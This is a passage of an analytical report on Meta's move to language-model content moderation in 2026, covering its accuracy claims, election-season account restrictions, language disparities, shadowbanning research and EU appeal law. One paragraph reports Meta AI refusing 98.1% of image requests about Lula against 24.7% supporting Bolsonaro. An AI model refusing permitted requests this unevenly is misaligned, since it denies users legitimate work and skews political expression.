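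Meta also reported some early results. One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta gave no comparable figures for hate speech or incitement, where people disagree more about what counts as a violation and where news stories are most likely to be flagged by mistake.

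The change appears to have gone further by June, when language models had already replaced half of all human review requests, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta wanted them to handle nine out of ten requests for some types of content by the end of the year. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that the plan also covers advertisements. According to the *Financial Times*, Meta had been using Google's Gemini and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. In Meta's internal tests, language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. Some employees think Meta is moving too fast. Meta disputes this.

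Outsiders can't check any of these figures without more information.

| Claim | What outsiders would need to check it |
|---|---|
| Models handle half of review requests, and soon nine in ten for some content | Counts by rule, country and language, and how often a person checks the model's decision |
| 13% fewer errors | Wrongful removals and missed violations counted separately, and who decided the right answers |
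| 10% more violations found | The test posts, including a random sample of posts that nobody had flagged |
| Languages spoken by 98% of people online | A list of the languages, with error rates based on native speakers' judgments |
| Gemini replaced by Muse Spark | Both models' verdicts on the same posts, under the same rules |

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and that a model must meet "specific accuracy benchmarks" before deployment. It doesn't give the benchmarks.

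### How fewer errors can mean more wrongful removals

The 13% and 10% figures could both be accurate even if language models remove more permitted posts than human reviewers do. Suppose reviewers and a model judge the same 1,000 posts, 360 of which break a rule.

| | Reviewers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 300 | 330 |
| Violations missed | 60 | 30 |
| Permitted posts removed | 40 | 57 |
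| Total errors | 100 | 87 |

If reviewers caught 300 violations and made 100 errors, 40 of them wrongful removals, a model that caught 10% more violations and made 13% fewer errors would wrongly remove over 40% more posts. Each extra violation caught is one fewer miss, so misses would fall by 30. Total errors would fall by only 13, so wrongful removals would have to rise by 17. Wrongful removals rose at Meta if its reviewers had caught more than 1.3 violations for every error they made, assuming both of Meta's percentages come from the same posts and "errors" includes both misses and wrongful removals. That seems likely for queues with many violations and unlikely for queues with very few. Meta could settle the question by publishing separate figures for misses and wrongful removals.

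In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta states that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content that people produced in a quarter. If the total was 200 billion, that figure would allow for almost 200 million wrongful removals, or about two million a day, though the true number may be far lower. Meta calls this measure "enforcement precision", but precision normally means the share of removals that are correct. If Meta removed a billion of those 200 billion items and 100 million of the removals were mistakes, a tenth of its removals would be wrong, but the mistakes would be only 0.05% of all content. The figure also leaves out demotions.

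Meta also plans to use AI to measure how much prohibited content remains on its platforms. This could let it check many more posts than people can. But if the measuring model makes the same errors as the enforcing model, it will miss the same violations and count the same wrongful removals as correct. Changes in how people review posts can also shift these measurements. The estimated share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to changes in reviewers' training and procedures. Switching from people to a model could easily have an effect of similar size. Meta would need to have both judge the same sample for a while to separate that effect from a real change.

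### More languages and faster reviews

Meta says it previously covered around 80 languages, so reaching 98% of people online may be a real improvement for people whose languages had no classifier. But the percentage counts people, many of whom speak more than one language. Someone who speaks English and Igbo counts as covered even if the system can't read Igbo. Coverage also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the test described earlier, ShieldGemma accepted Igbo prompts but flagged none of them.

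Reviewers in the earlier example fell further behind every day, but a language model could probably judge each of the 29,300 daily flags within minutes of its arrival. For a newspaper whose story is demoted during review, this speed may matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

A second check catches few mistakes if it makes the same ones as the first. The queue contained 19,800 wrongly flagged posts. Suppose, using hypothetical rates, that an independent reviewer mistakenly upholds 10% of these flags. Then 1,980 posts stay flagged. If a model instead repeats the first classifier's mistake on half of the posts and upholds 10% of the rest, 10,890 stay flagged. Meta could measure the real error rate by having experienced reviewers check a random sample of flags that a model has upheld.

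The *Financial Times* also reported that Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. These are probably better examples than first decisions, since someone looked at the post twice. But they cover only posts whose authors appealed, and authors can't appeal a demotion they don't know about. Meta says its Community Standards aren't changing, but the switch from Gemini to Muse Spark could still change the verdict on the newspaper's story.

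### News sites on a "safety blocklist"

Meta also makes a personal AI agent called Muse, which can browse the web for its user. In September 2026, someone posted online a copy of the files from a Muse agent's virtual machine. Bekavac and Mayer found in these files that the system gives "safety blocklist" as the reason when the agent tries to open a blocked address. The list includes the websites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

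The evidence comes from a single copy of the files, which a third party published. Bekavac and Mayer didn't access Meta's systems and report no explanation from the company. Meta might have blocked the sites because of copyright disputes, or because the publishers don't want automated visitors. Both would be understandable reasons, but most people wouldn't call either one a safety reason.

The list blocks whole websites by address, and nothing in the files shows that a language model chose them, so it also isn't evidence of a model's error. But it can still keep readers from the news. Someone who asks Muse about the protest could get an answer that leaves out the BBC's report, even if every classifier had correctly passed it.

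## Reported errors in elections and newsrooms, and what users and staff say

In the autumn of 2026, political campaigns in Brazil and the United States complained that Meta had cut them off from voters. Some had lawyers or a court's backing, so Meta had to explain its actions in more detail than it does to ordinary users.

To attribute a case like these to a language model, someone has to show that the platform restricted a post or account, that the restriction was a mistake, that a risk label caused the restriction, and that a language model produced the label. Meta has conceded some kind of error in every case in the table, but nobody has shown that a language model's label caused any of these errors.

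| Who | What Meta restricted | How long | Meta's explanation | Language-model label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas Reflector, April 2024 | Links to its website | Several hours, longer for one column | A security error | Not shown |
| President Lula's campaign, September and October 2026 | Its advertising account and, the campaign says, the reach of its posts | Unclear | Unrelated technical errors | Alleged in general terms |
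| No Kings Coalition, October 17, 2026 | Its Instagram account | 90 minutes hidden, about four hours before staff got back in | A security system mistook fast reading for a bot | Ruled out, if Meta's account is right |
| Latinos Con Angie, October 27, 2026 | An Instagram page for a Florida Senate candidate | About an hour | "Account integrity", later an error in its systems | Neither shown nor ruled out |

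### Lula's accounts and the electoral court

Ten days before the first round of Brazil's presidential election, Meta restricted the account that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign used for its official advertisements. The campaign asked Meta to restore it within six hours, according to *Meta restringe anúncios de Lula a 10 dias do 1º turno* (Luiz, 2026).

On October 10, two weeks before the runoff against Flávio Bolsonaro, Lula's campaign accused Meta of "algorithmic selectivity" in a complaint to the Superior Electoral Court. Richter (2026), in *TSE manda Meta esclarecer restrições a postagens da campanha de Lula*, reports that Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze gave Meta 48 hours to say whether it had limited the distribution of Lula's posts, excluded them from recommendations or blocked them in some places. He observed that everything in the complaint had happened in an environment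 that only Meta controls.

The campaign had some evidence of its own. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) describes comments that called Bolsonaro a future prisoner ("futuro presidiário"), which Meta's automatic translation turned into "future president". A language model could easily make that mistake, but unlike a risk label, a mistranslation changes what readers think a comment means rather than how many of them see it.

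The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo then reported internal messages in which Meta's staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had been more restricted than Bolsonaro's. This is better evidence than the campaign's complaint, because the staff had no obvious reason to help Lula. But according to the same report, engineers attributed the problem to technical faults.

On October 15 the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Four days later the court found Meta's reply inadequate and gave the company 24 hours to prove it had complied. Meta denied favouring anyone and listed 17 measures, including a promise that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Bolsonaro's campaign joined the case and said Meta had treated it unfairly too.

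Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed by candidate, which undermined Meta's explanation that the fault was technical. That doesn't quite follow, because a technical fault can affect one side more without anyone intending it. For example, a faulty filter might react to accounts that many people report, and one candidate's opponents might report more. But this would hardly reassure the affected candidate, and calling the fault "technical" doesn't explain why it hit one campaign harder.

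Lula won the runoff on October 25 with 51.8% of the valid votes. On November 10 the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais, based on 500,000 reais a day for three days and 1 million a day for six (Macia, 2026, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*). The fine is about $1.5 million at Wallace's exchange rate, equal to roughly four minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue.

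The fine was for how Meta answered the court. Bellizze wrote that Meta had replied late, substituted its own deadlines for the court's, filed reports in English and made statements too general to verify. He declined to find that Meta had deliberately tried to unbalance the election, saying such a finding would require robust proof of intent in a separate proceeding. So the ruling doesn't establish that Meta's systems suppressed Lula's posts.

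The court also kept Meta's technical documents about its algorithms sealed. Lula's campaign may read other documents that Meta filed to show compliance, but some only at the court and without taking copies. Even the side that won can't check whether a classifier had labelled its posts.

Meta AI, the company's chatbot, refused 98.1% of requests for images related to Lula and 24.7% of requests for images supporting Bolsonaro, according to data Meta filed in the case. This gap is far larger than most that researchers have found in tests of classifiers, but it concerns refusals to create content, as did the Oversight Board's test with protest flyers. A safeguard against fake images of a sitting president could produce such a gap without any system labelling users' posts. Bellizze accepted that Meta had reduced the difference but found no proof that it now treated the candidates identically.

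Federal prosecutors opened their own inquiry into Meta's takedowns and filed a civil suit on October 21. That case may cover in more detail how the systems work, since the electoral court mostly had to decide whether Meta had obeyed its orders.

### No Kings and a tool that read too fast

The No Kings Coalition organises protests against President Trump. On October 17, while it was holding events across the United States to encourage early voting, Instagram hid its account at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the No Kings Coalition (2026) wrote that the page became visible again at 3:03 p.m. and that its administrators regained full access at 5:41 p.m.

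In the first of Meta's two explanations for the suspension, Andy Stone, its head of communications, said that accounts which post, share or comment very frequently can trigger automated systems. The coalition replied that it had posted "only a handful of times" in the previous 24 hours (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*).

The next day Stone gave a different cause. He said Meta's network security systems had detected a tool from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the usual rate. The bursts of requests looked like a bot rather than a person browsing, he said, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026).

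If this is right, the language model in this case was the target of Meta's system rather than the classifier. Software that counts requests can work without any information about a post's subject. The case would then be good evidence that automated security can silence a political group at a very bad time, but no evidence about the values in a moderation model.

This explanation is plausible, since tools that collect data from websites do read in fast bursts. But Meta had been just as definite about its first explanation, and the new one doesn't obviously account for everything the coalition noticed. The coalition asked in its letter why the hashtag #NoKings stopped showing posts on Instagram's desktop site for part of the afternoon, which an alarm about one account shouldn't cause. It also asked for Meta's enforcement logs, which could settle the matter, and for details of any part AI agents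 play in building or running the automated systems.

Meta says an automated review determined about an hour after the suspension that it was a mistake. According to the coalition, the administrators, who needed the account that afternoon, then waited roughly another three hours. Whichever cause is correct, most of the delay came after the mistake had been identified.

Fourteen state attorneys general wrote to Meta on October 26. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Calls on Meta to Protect Legitimate Political Activity* (2026) says the suspension raised "red flags" about protections for legitimate political speech. According to Henderson (2026), in *Angie Nixon Instagram Latino Page Suspended During Rally*, the attorneys general asked whether any human reviewers had been involved and which other legitimate election accounts Meta had suspended, with answers due by October 29. The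 second question is more useful because it covers accounts that nobody has heard of.

### One hour in Florida

On October 27, a week before the American midterm elections, Instagram suspended Latinos Con Angie, the page Angie Nixon's campaign ran for Latino voters. Nixon, the Democratic candidate for the U.S. Senate, was holding a rally for Puerto Rican voters in Florida, and her staff were posting from it to the page when Instagram suspended it.

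The notice said that the account, or activity on it, didn't follow the rules on "account integrity". Carbonaro (2026) reports in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* that the campaign had until April 25, 2027 to appeal. Although that would be ample time for an ordinary user, the deadline was useless to a candidate with seven days left. The page came back after about an hour.

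McMorris (2026) reported in *Meta Suspends Angie Nixon's Latino Outreach Instagram Page* that Meta still hadn't publicly explained the suspension two days later. By November 3, Wallace had reported that Meta blamed an error in its automated systems.

That leaves the cause open. Account integrity rules cover problems such as fake accounts, impersonation and coordinated activity. A fairly simple program that doesn't process the text of posts could flag a second page with a politician's name on it, posting quickly during an event, as impersonation. A language model may instead have misclassified the page. Nothing published about the suspension supports a connection to the higher error rates that some classifiers show outside English, although the campaign wrote to Latino voters.

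Sherrod Brown, another Senate candidate, made an even vaguer complaint in Ohio, telling supporters that half of the campaign's Facebook advertisements had stopped running for 48 hours without notice, just before early voting. Brown (2026), in *A technical glitch on Facebook just cost us thousands and thousands*, blames a glitch but admits that the campaign was "not entirely sure why" it happened. The message was also about a shortfall in donations, so Brown had a reason to make the damage sound serious. The campaign could not have told from its office whether the cause was a risk label, a billing fault or a broken server.

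### When the restricted account is a publisher

The best-known American case involving a newsroom dates from April 2024, when Facebook removed posts that linked to the Kansas Reflector, a nonprofit news site, and told users that the links posed a security risk. The Reflector had just published a column by Dave Kendall, a documentary maker, that criticised Facebook for limiting the promotion of a film about climate change. Most of the links worked again within hours, but links to the column stayed blocked for longer. When the journalist Marisa Kabas republished the column on her own site, Facebook blocked her links too.

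Stone, who would later explain the No Kings suspension, apologised and said the error was unrelated to the Reflector's criticism of Meta. Many people found that hard to believe. Facebook also blocked the column on another site, which suggests that its system was reacting to something on the page and not just to the Reflector's address. But this could be innocent, because scammers copy the same fake page from one address to another, and comparing pages helps security software catch them. Meta never published enough detail to show which explanation is right, and nobody has shown that a language model processed the column.

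For a small newsroom, a security block can be worse than demotion. It affects every story, including those no classifier has flagged, and readers see a warning that the site is dangerous. Some will presumably remember the warning after the links start working again.

In September 2026, Instagram suspended a series of LGBTQ+ accounts belonging to venues, publications and community figures. *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions* (Wells, 2026) reports that Meta restored them. A classifier may have mistaken talk about sexuality for sexual content, since moderation services often wrongly flag texts that mention identity groups. Organised false reports from hostile users could also explain the suspensions.

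Legum lists other mistakes Meta has admitted. In September 2026 it disabled the accounts of Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. It also rejected advertisements for *Musk*, a critical documentary about Elon Musk. Legum suspects a political pattern, because most of the people on the list had criticised Trump or his allies.

The list can't show that on its own. Legum was collecting cases that involved Trump's critics, so it would look much the same if Meta had wrongly suspended just as many of his supporters. A fair test would start with all the political accounts that Meta suspended by mistake in some period, which is close to what the attorneys general requested.

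Some removals are deliberate human decisions rather than errors. In October 2025 the Justice Department asked Meta to take down a Facebook page that tracked immigration agents in Chicago, and Meta did so. If Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, hadn't made the request public, outsiders might well have suspected an algorithmic mistake.

### Arabic, Hebrew and four smaller research projects

One review used Meta's internal data to examine errors affecting whole language communities. After fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which interviewed staff and affected users and published the review, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, in September 2022.

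BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, and left up more violating content in Hebrew. Meta's systems also detected potentially violating posts in Arabic at much higher rates before anyone reported them. One cause was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Hebrew speakers could therefore avoid the false positives such a classifier produces, but targets of abuse in Hebrew got less protection.

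BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, and that Meta sometimes sent Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. If both are true, human review probably missed many of the classifier's mistakes.

A contractor's employee, not a model, made one of the most notorious errors by adding #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. The employee had copied terms from an American government list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group. Al-Aqsa is also the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, where some of the events of that month took place. Instagram users who searched for the hashtag couldn't find posts about it, which to outsiders looked like the work of a biased algorithm.

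BSR concluded that the bias was unintentional. The review is old and describes the classifiers that language models are now replacing. It is still unusually strong evidence because it compares two languages on a live platform and examines causes. Nothing as detailed exists for Meta's newer systems.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, had no such access. In 2024 and 2025 it published studies of moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. The studies were based on online surveys of frequent social media users and on interviews with people such as content moderators, creators and activists. The Maghrebi survey had more than 500 respondents in Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia. Because respondents to such surveys are volunteers and frequent users, the results can't give an error rate for all speakers of a language.

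The interviews are more informative, especially those with moderators. Some moderators in the Maghreb said they had to review posts from all over the Arab world, in dialects they could barely understand. BSR had suspected this problem, and any model trained on those moderators' decisions would learn their misunderstandings too.

The Kiswahili study compared global platforms, which apply roughly the same rules everywhere, with JamiiForums, a Tanzanian site that writes its own rules for local users. Local rules can take account of local politics, but they can also bring the platform closer to a government that wants criticism taken down. A classifier built in Tanzania therefore wouldn't necessarily treat Tanzanian journalists better than one built in California.

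Tamil speakers told CDT they believed platforms had suppressed political posts, and described changing their spelling to get past filters. By contrast, platforms did little to moderate Quechua, and many Quechua speakers do at least some of their online writing in Spanish. A low number of wrongful removals in Quechua may therefore mean only that hardly any systems screen Quechua posts.

### What Meta's employees told the *Guardian*

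On November 25, 2026, the *Guardian* published accounts from Meta employees who thought the company was handing moderation to AI too fast. One called the change "really a mess" and described trying to contact teams about a problem and finding that those teams no longer existed. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises these accounts and quotes two of the employees.

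The employees said the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. They described "skeleton teams", some half their former size. One said that even people with a contact at Meta now find it very hard to reach anybody who can help with a complicated case.

Some staff also suggested that opaque AI systems can obscure contentious moderation decisions, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). This is a serious charge but hard to test, because a company would say "the system made an error" whether it was honestly reporting a glitch or lying about a decision it regretted.

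Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone on its platforms and called claims of enforcement based on political affiliation "baseless". It repeated that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people and said users can appeal.

The employees and the company could both be right, because Meta's figure of 13% fewer mistakes is an average. Suppose human reviewers made 100 mistakes, 95 on posts in widely spoken languages and 5 on posts in smaller languages. If a model made 15% fewer mistakes in the first group and 25% more in the second, the total would fall to 87. Meta could accurately report a 13% improvement even if an employee who works on Tamil or Kiswahili saw more mistakes than before.

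The employees are well placed to describe staffing and how hard it is to get a mistake fixed, but less able to judge how often the models fail, because someone who handles complaints sees mistakes all day and almost none of the correct decisions. They also spoke anonymously, and they might lose their jobs to the systems they were describing. Their claim about languages still fits the results of most independent tests. Their testimony is more useful for identifying where to look for errors than for estimating how common those errors are.

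People with no connection to politics also complain about wrongful bans. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, attributed mistaken deletions on Facebook and Instagram to AI in July. The autumn cases attracted more attention because of who was involved and when they happened.

### People who think a platform is hiding them

All of these cases involve something the account owner could see. Demotion is harder to see, and most of what researchers know about users' experience of it is about what users suspect.

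Gabriel Nicholas's *Shedding Light on Shadowbanning* (2022), also for CDT, reported a survey in which nearly one in ten American social media users believed that a platform had shadow-banned them in the past year. Men, Republicans, Hispanic people and people who aren't cisgender were more likely than others to say so, a mix that no single account of a platform's politics explains. The figure isn't a rate of demotion, because some of these people had probably just written posts that few others liked, while some who had been demoted never noticed.

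Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) asked about removal, which people can report more reliably. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, they surveyed 207 and then 909 people, and found that conservative, transgender and Black participants all reported more removals than others. Conservatives tended to describe losing posts that platforms considered offensive or false, while transgender and Black participants more often described losing posts about their own identity or about racism, which the rules either allowed or didn't clearly forbid. Two groups can therefore make the same number of complaints even if platforms wrongly removed far more posts from one of them, and equalising removals between the groups would not address those mistakes.

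For *"What are you doing, TikTok?"*, Delmonaco and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people from marginalised groups who believed that platforms had shadow-banned them. Participants said they looked for evidence by comparing view counts, asking friends to search for their accounts and posting the same thing twice with different words. These are sensible tests, but ordinary variation in a feed makes most of them inconclusive.

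A rough calculation shows how hard it is to detect demotion from view counts. Suppose a writer's posts average 5,000 views, with a standard deviation of 2,500, and a platform starts demoting all of them, cutting their views by 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with an ordinary statistical test, the writer would have to compare about 44 posts from before the change with 44 from after it. A newspaper that publishes 20 stories a day would have enough in less than a week. Someone who posts once a week would need most of a year on either side. Real view counts vary more, so the true numbers would be higher, and neither the newspaper nor the weekly writer could rule out that readers had lost interest. The test also cannot detect the demotion of a single post.

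People who can't find out which words a platform penalises tend to avoid those they suspect. For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023), Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators who used altered words like "unalive" because they expected the platform to penalise them for using the real ones. The creators had mostly worked out for themselves which words were risky, from experience, rumours and watching what others avoided.

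A mistaken belief about a classifier can therefore suppress speech as effectively as the classifier does. If writers think that "genocide" or "abortion" gets a post demoted, some will avoid the word regardless of how the model treats it. Making the classifier more accurate won't change this unless writers learn of the improvement and believe it. Platforms' counts of false positives also leave out posts that people decided not to write.

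### The cases nobody hears about

Lula is a president, Nixon was a candidate for the Senate, and the No Kings Coalition has millions of supporters. Meta made the two American accounts visible again within about an hour and a half, probably in part because so many people complained. An Albanian protest group has to hope that a journalist takes an interest. A woman who runs a neighbourhood news page in Tamil may never get past the appeal form, in which case only Meta will have a record of her case.

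Reported cases are therefore a poor guide to how common errors are, and probably also to which kinds occur. They overrepresent suspensions, which are visible, and errors during election seasons, when reporters are looking for them, and they underrepresent demotion and errors in small languages.

Counts compiled by monitoring groups have the same weakness. Repro Uncensored, which tracks online censorship, recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in 2025 (about 18 a month) and 657 in the first half of 2026 (about 110 a month). Meta introduced its more advanced systems during that half-year, so the timing fits the employees' story. But a group that becomes better known will hear about more takedowns even if the actual number stays the same, and the count doesn't separate mistakes made by a language model from those made by an older classifier, a security system or a person.

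## Existing appeals and what they catch

Most people whose posts disappear have no journalist or electoral court to take up their case. They can complain to the platform, and some can then go to an out-of-court body, to Meta's Oversight Board or to a court.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Usual speed | What a win changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's own appeal | Most users, and by right in the EU | In the EU, removal, demotion, lost income and suspension | Hours to weeks | The post or account |
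| Out-of-court body | Users in the EU | The same decisions, within limits each body sets | About two months at one large body | The post or account, if the platform agrees |
| Oversight Board | Users of Meta's platforms who have lost an appeal to Meta | The few cases the Board picks | Up to 30 days if urgent, otherwise months | The post, and sometimes Meta's rules |
| Court | Anyone with a legal claim and the money to pursue it | Depends on the country | Months or years | Usually only the claimant's case |

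None of these routes is meant to correct a classifier. A successful appeal to the platform may still eventually correct one, without the person who appealed ever knowing, since Meta reportedly trained its models partly on past appeal decisions.

### What European law promises

The *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2022), or DSA, gives users in the EU the right to be told the reasons for a moderation decision, to complain about it and to get an outside opinion, wherever the platform is based. Suppose the local newspaper with the protest story is in the EU, and a platform demotes the story because its incitement score is 0.62.

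Article 17 requires the platform to send the newspaper a "clear and specific" statement of reasons no later than the day the demotion begins. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, the statement must identify the restriction as a demotion, give the facts behind it and the rule the story supposedly broke, and explain how to challenge the decision. Where relevant, it must also give the demotion's duration and the countries it covers. The platform must also disclose any use of automation to find the story or make the decision.

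It doesn't have to disclose the score, the threshold or the kind of model. A sentence such as "we used automated means" would probably be enough, so the newspaper couldn't tell whether a language model or an older classifier had flagged its story.

The duty is also limited to posts that the platform restricts because it considers them illegal or in breach of its terms. If a ranking model ranks the story low because it predicts few clicks, the platform owes the newspaper no explanation. Whether Article 17 covers a "low quality" label may depend on whether the platform's terms mention quality.

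Under Article 20, the newspaper has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform can't make it "solely on the basis of automated means". The article doesn't specify how much a person has to do, so someone who approves a model's recommendation every few seconds might satisfy the wording but would hardly serve its purpose. The six months start when the platform informs the newspaper of its decision, so they never start for a demotion the platform doesn't disclose.

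Article 21 lets the newspaper take the dispute to any certified out-of-court body, even if it hasn't complained to the platform first. Both sides must engage in good faith, and the body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 for very complex disputes. Its decision isn't binding. Small companies' platforms are exempt from Articles 20 and 21 but not from Article 17.

Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that the biggest platforms face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. The European Commission enforces the rules against these platforms, and added Reddit and Roblox to its list of them in August 2026. In October 2025, it made a preliminary finding that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems didn't let users explain their side or supply evidence. Meta disputed this. If the finding is correct, the defect would be serious for the newspaper, whose whole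 case is that it was quoting someone.

### A day's notice for news publishers

Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied in the European Union since August 8, 2025, gives news organisations an extra protection. A very large platform must send a publisher its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis, before it removes the publisher's story or restricts its visibility for breaking the platform's terms.

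This is the only rule discussed here that takes effect before a story loses readers. If the typical post has almost no audience left after a day, as Pfeffer and colleagues found for tweets, a story that stays at full reach for those 24 hours keeps most of its readers even if the publisher loses the dispute. But the platform has to build the delay into its systems. A classifier that demotes any post scoring above 0.60 would first need to check whether the author is a protected publisher, and wait if so.

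To qualify, a publisher has to declare that it is editorially independent of governments and political parties, that it is overseen by a regulator or a recognised press council in an EU country, and that people review or take editorial responsibility for any AI-written content it publishes. It must also meet ownership-disclosure rules. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) recommend a simple checklist that covers all of a publisher's accounts, and advise platforms not to reject a declaration for lack of supporting documents. The definition of a media provider can include freelancers, but a witness who films a police raid probably doesn't qualify, and neither does an activist whose Kurdish-language news page isn't overseen by a press council.

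ALIA's *European Media Freedom Act*, a guide from Luxembourg's media regulator, stresses that Article 18 doesn't prevent removal. A platform can read the newspaper's reply and still demote the story. The exceptions are also wide. Platforms don't have to give advance notice when they act against illegal content, protect minors or carry out their DSA duty to reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to elections and civic discourse. A platform could therefore argue that it demoted a political story to reduce those risks and didn't have to give notice, and publishers would lose the protection where they most want it.

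Publishers get priority when they complain, and a platform that repeatedly restricts a publisher without good grounds has to discuss the problem with that publisher. Each year, platforms also have to publish how many restrictions they placed on declared publishers for breaking their terms, and which rules they relied on. These counts could show whether platforms apply incitement rules to newsrooms unusually often, but not how many of the restrictions were mistakes.

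### Appeals answered by more AI

An appeal to the platform can be quick but useless. Constantin, drawing on reporting by the *New York Times*, describes Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. In March 2026, Meta told her it had flagged their Facebook and Instagram accounts, which had nearly a million followers, for breaking its rules on fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

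Constantin describes the appeal as automated. If no qualified person supervised it, Meta broke Article 20, which applies because the Hansons live in the EU. Meta had said that same month that people would continue to decide appeals against disabled accounts. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

Meta's spokesman said the company's older tools had banned all five accounts the *Times* asked about. If so, these cases are evidence of a bad appeals process but not of bad language models. They also show that how the first decision was made matters little to someone who can't get it reviewed. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote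 to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the *Times* stepped in.

Another account holder, an influencer, got his account back, lost it again within days over copyright, and then got it back a second time. A successful appeal reverses one decision but doesn't protect the account from later flags by the same classifier or another one.

Using AI for appeals isn't necessarily worse for users than human review. A person who reviews hundreds of appeals a day may do little more than confirm the recommendation on the screen, and a good model that takes the user's explanation as input might do better. But if the same model, or a closely related one, is used for both the original decision and the appeal, the result for the newspaper's headline will probably be the same.

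### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports Commission figures on appeals made through platforms' own systems. In the DSA's first two years, users across the EU contested about 165 million moderation decisions this way, and platforms reversed around 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Because that rate covers only contested decisions, it doesn't show that platforms get 30% of all their decisions wrong.

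Suppose a platform restricts 10,000 posts, 1,500 of them wrongly. Users appeal 20% of the wrong restrictions and 4% of the correct ones, which makes 300 + 340 = 640 appeals. Reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong restrictions they see and uphold all the correct ones, so they reverse 240 decisions. The reversal rate is 240 / 640, or 37.5%, while the true error rate is 15%. Appeals correct only 240 of the 1,500 errors, or 16%.

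In general, if *e* is the share of restrictions that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong restrictions that authors appeal, *d* the share of correct ones they appeal and *r* the share of appealed errors that reviewers correct, then

reversal rate = *ear* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*d*).

A platform that publishes only the reversal rate leaves outsiders with one equation and four unknowns. The table shows how misleading comparisons can be.

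| | Original example | Group that appeals a quarter as often | More accurate platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong restrictions | 1,500 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Appeals against wrong restrictions | 300 | 75 | 100 |
| Appeals against correct restrictions | 340 | 85 | 95 |
| Decisions reversed | 240 | 60 | 80 |
| Reversal rate | 37.5% | 37.5% | 41% |
| Error rate | 15% | 15% | 5% |
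| Errors repaired | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The people in the middle column might speak a language in which the platform offers no appeal form, or they might expect to lose. The platform corrects only one in 25 of the errors that affect them, but their reversal rate is the same as everyone else's, so checking reversal rates by language would not reveal the problem. In the last column, the platform makes a third as many errors but has a higher reversal rate, because people there rarely appeal restrictions they deserved.

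In practice, reviewers also sometimes restore posts that do break a rule, and a reversal may rest on new information the classifier never had, such as proof that someone hacked the account. Meta reports that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. A bug like that could raise the quarter's reversal rate even if the classifier's ordinary accuracy hadn't changed.

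### An outside opinion, often without the post

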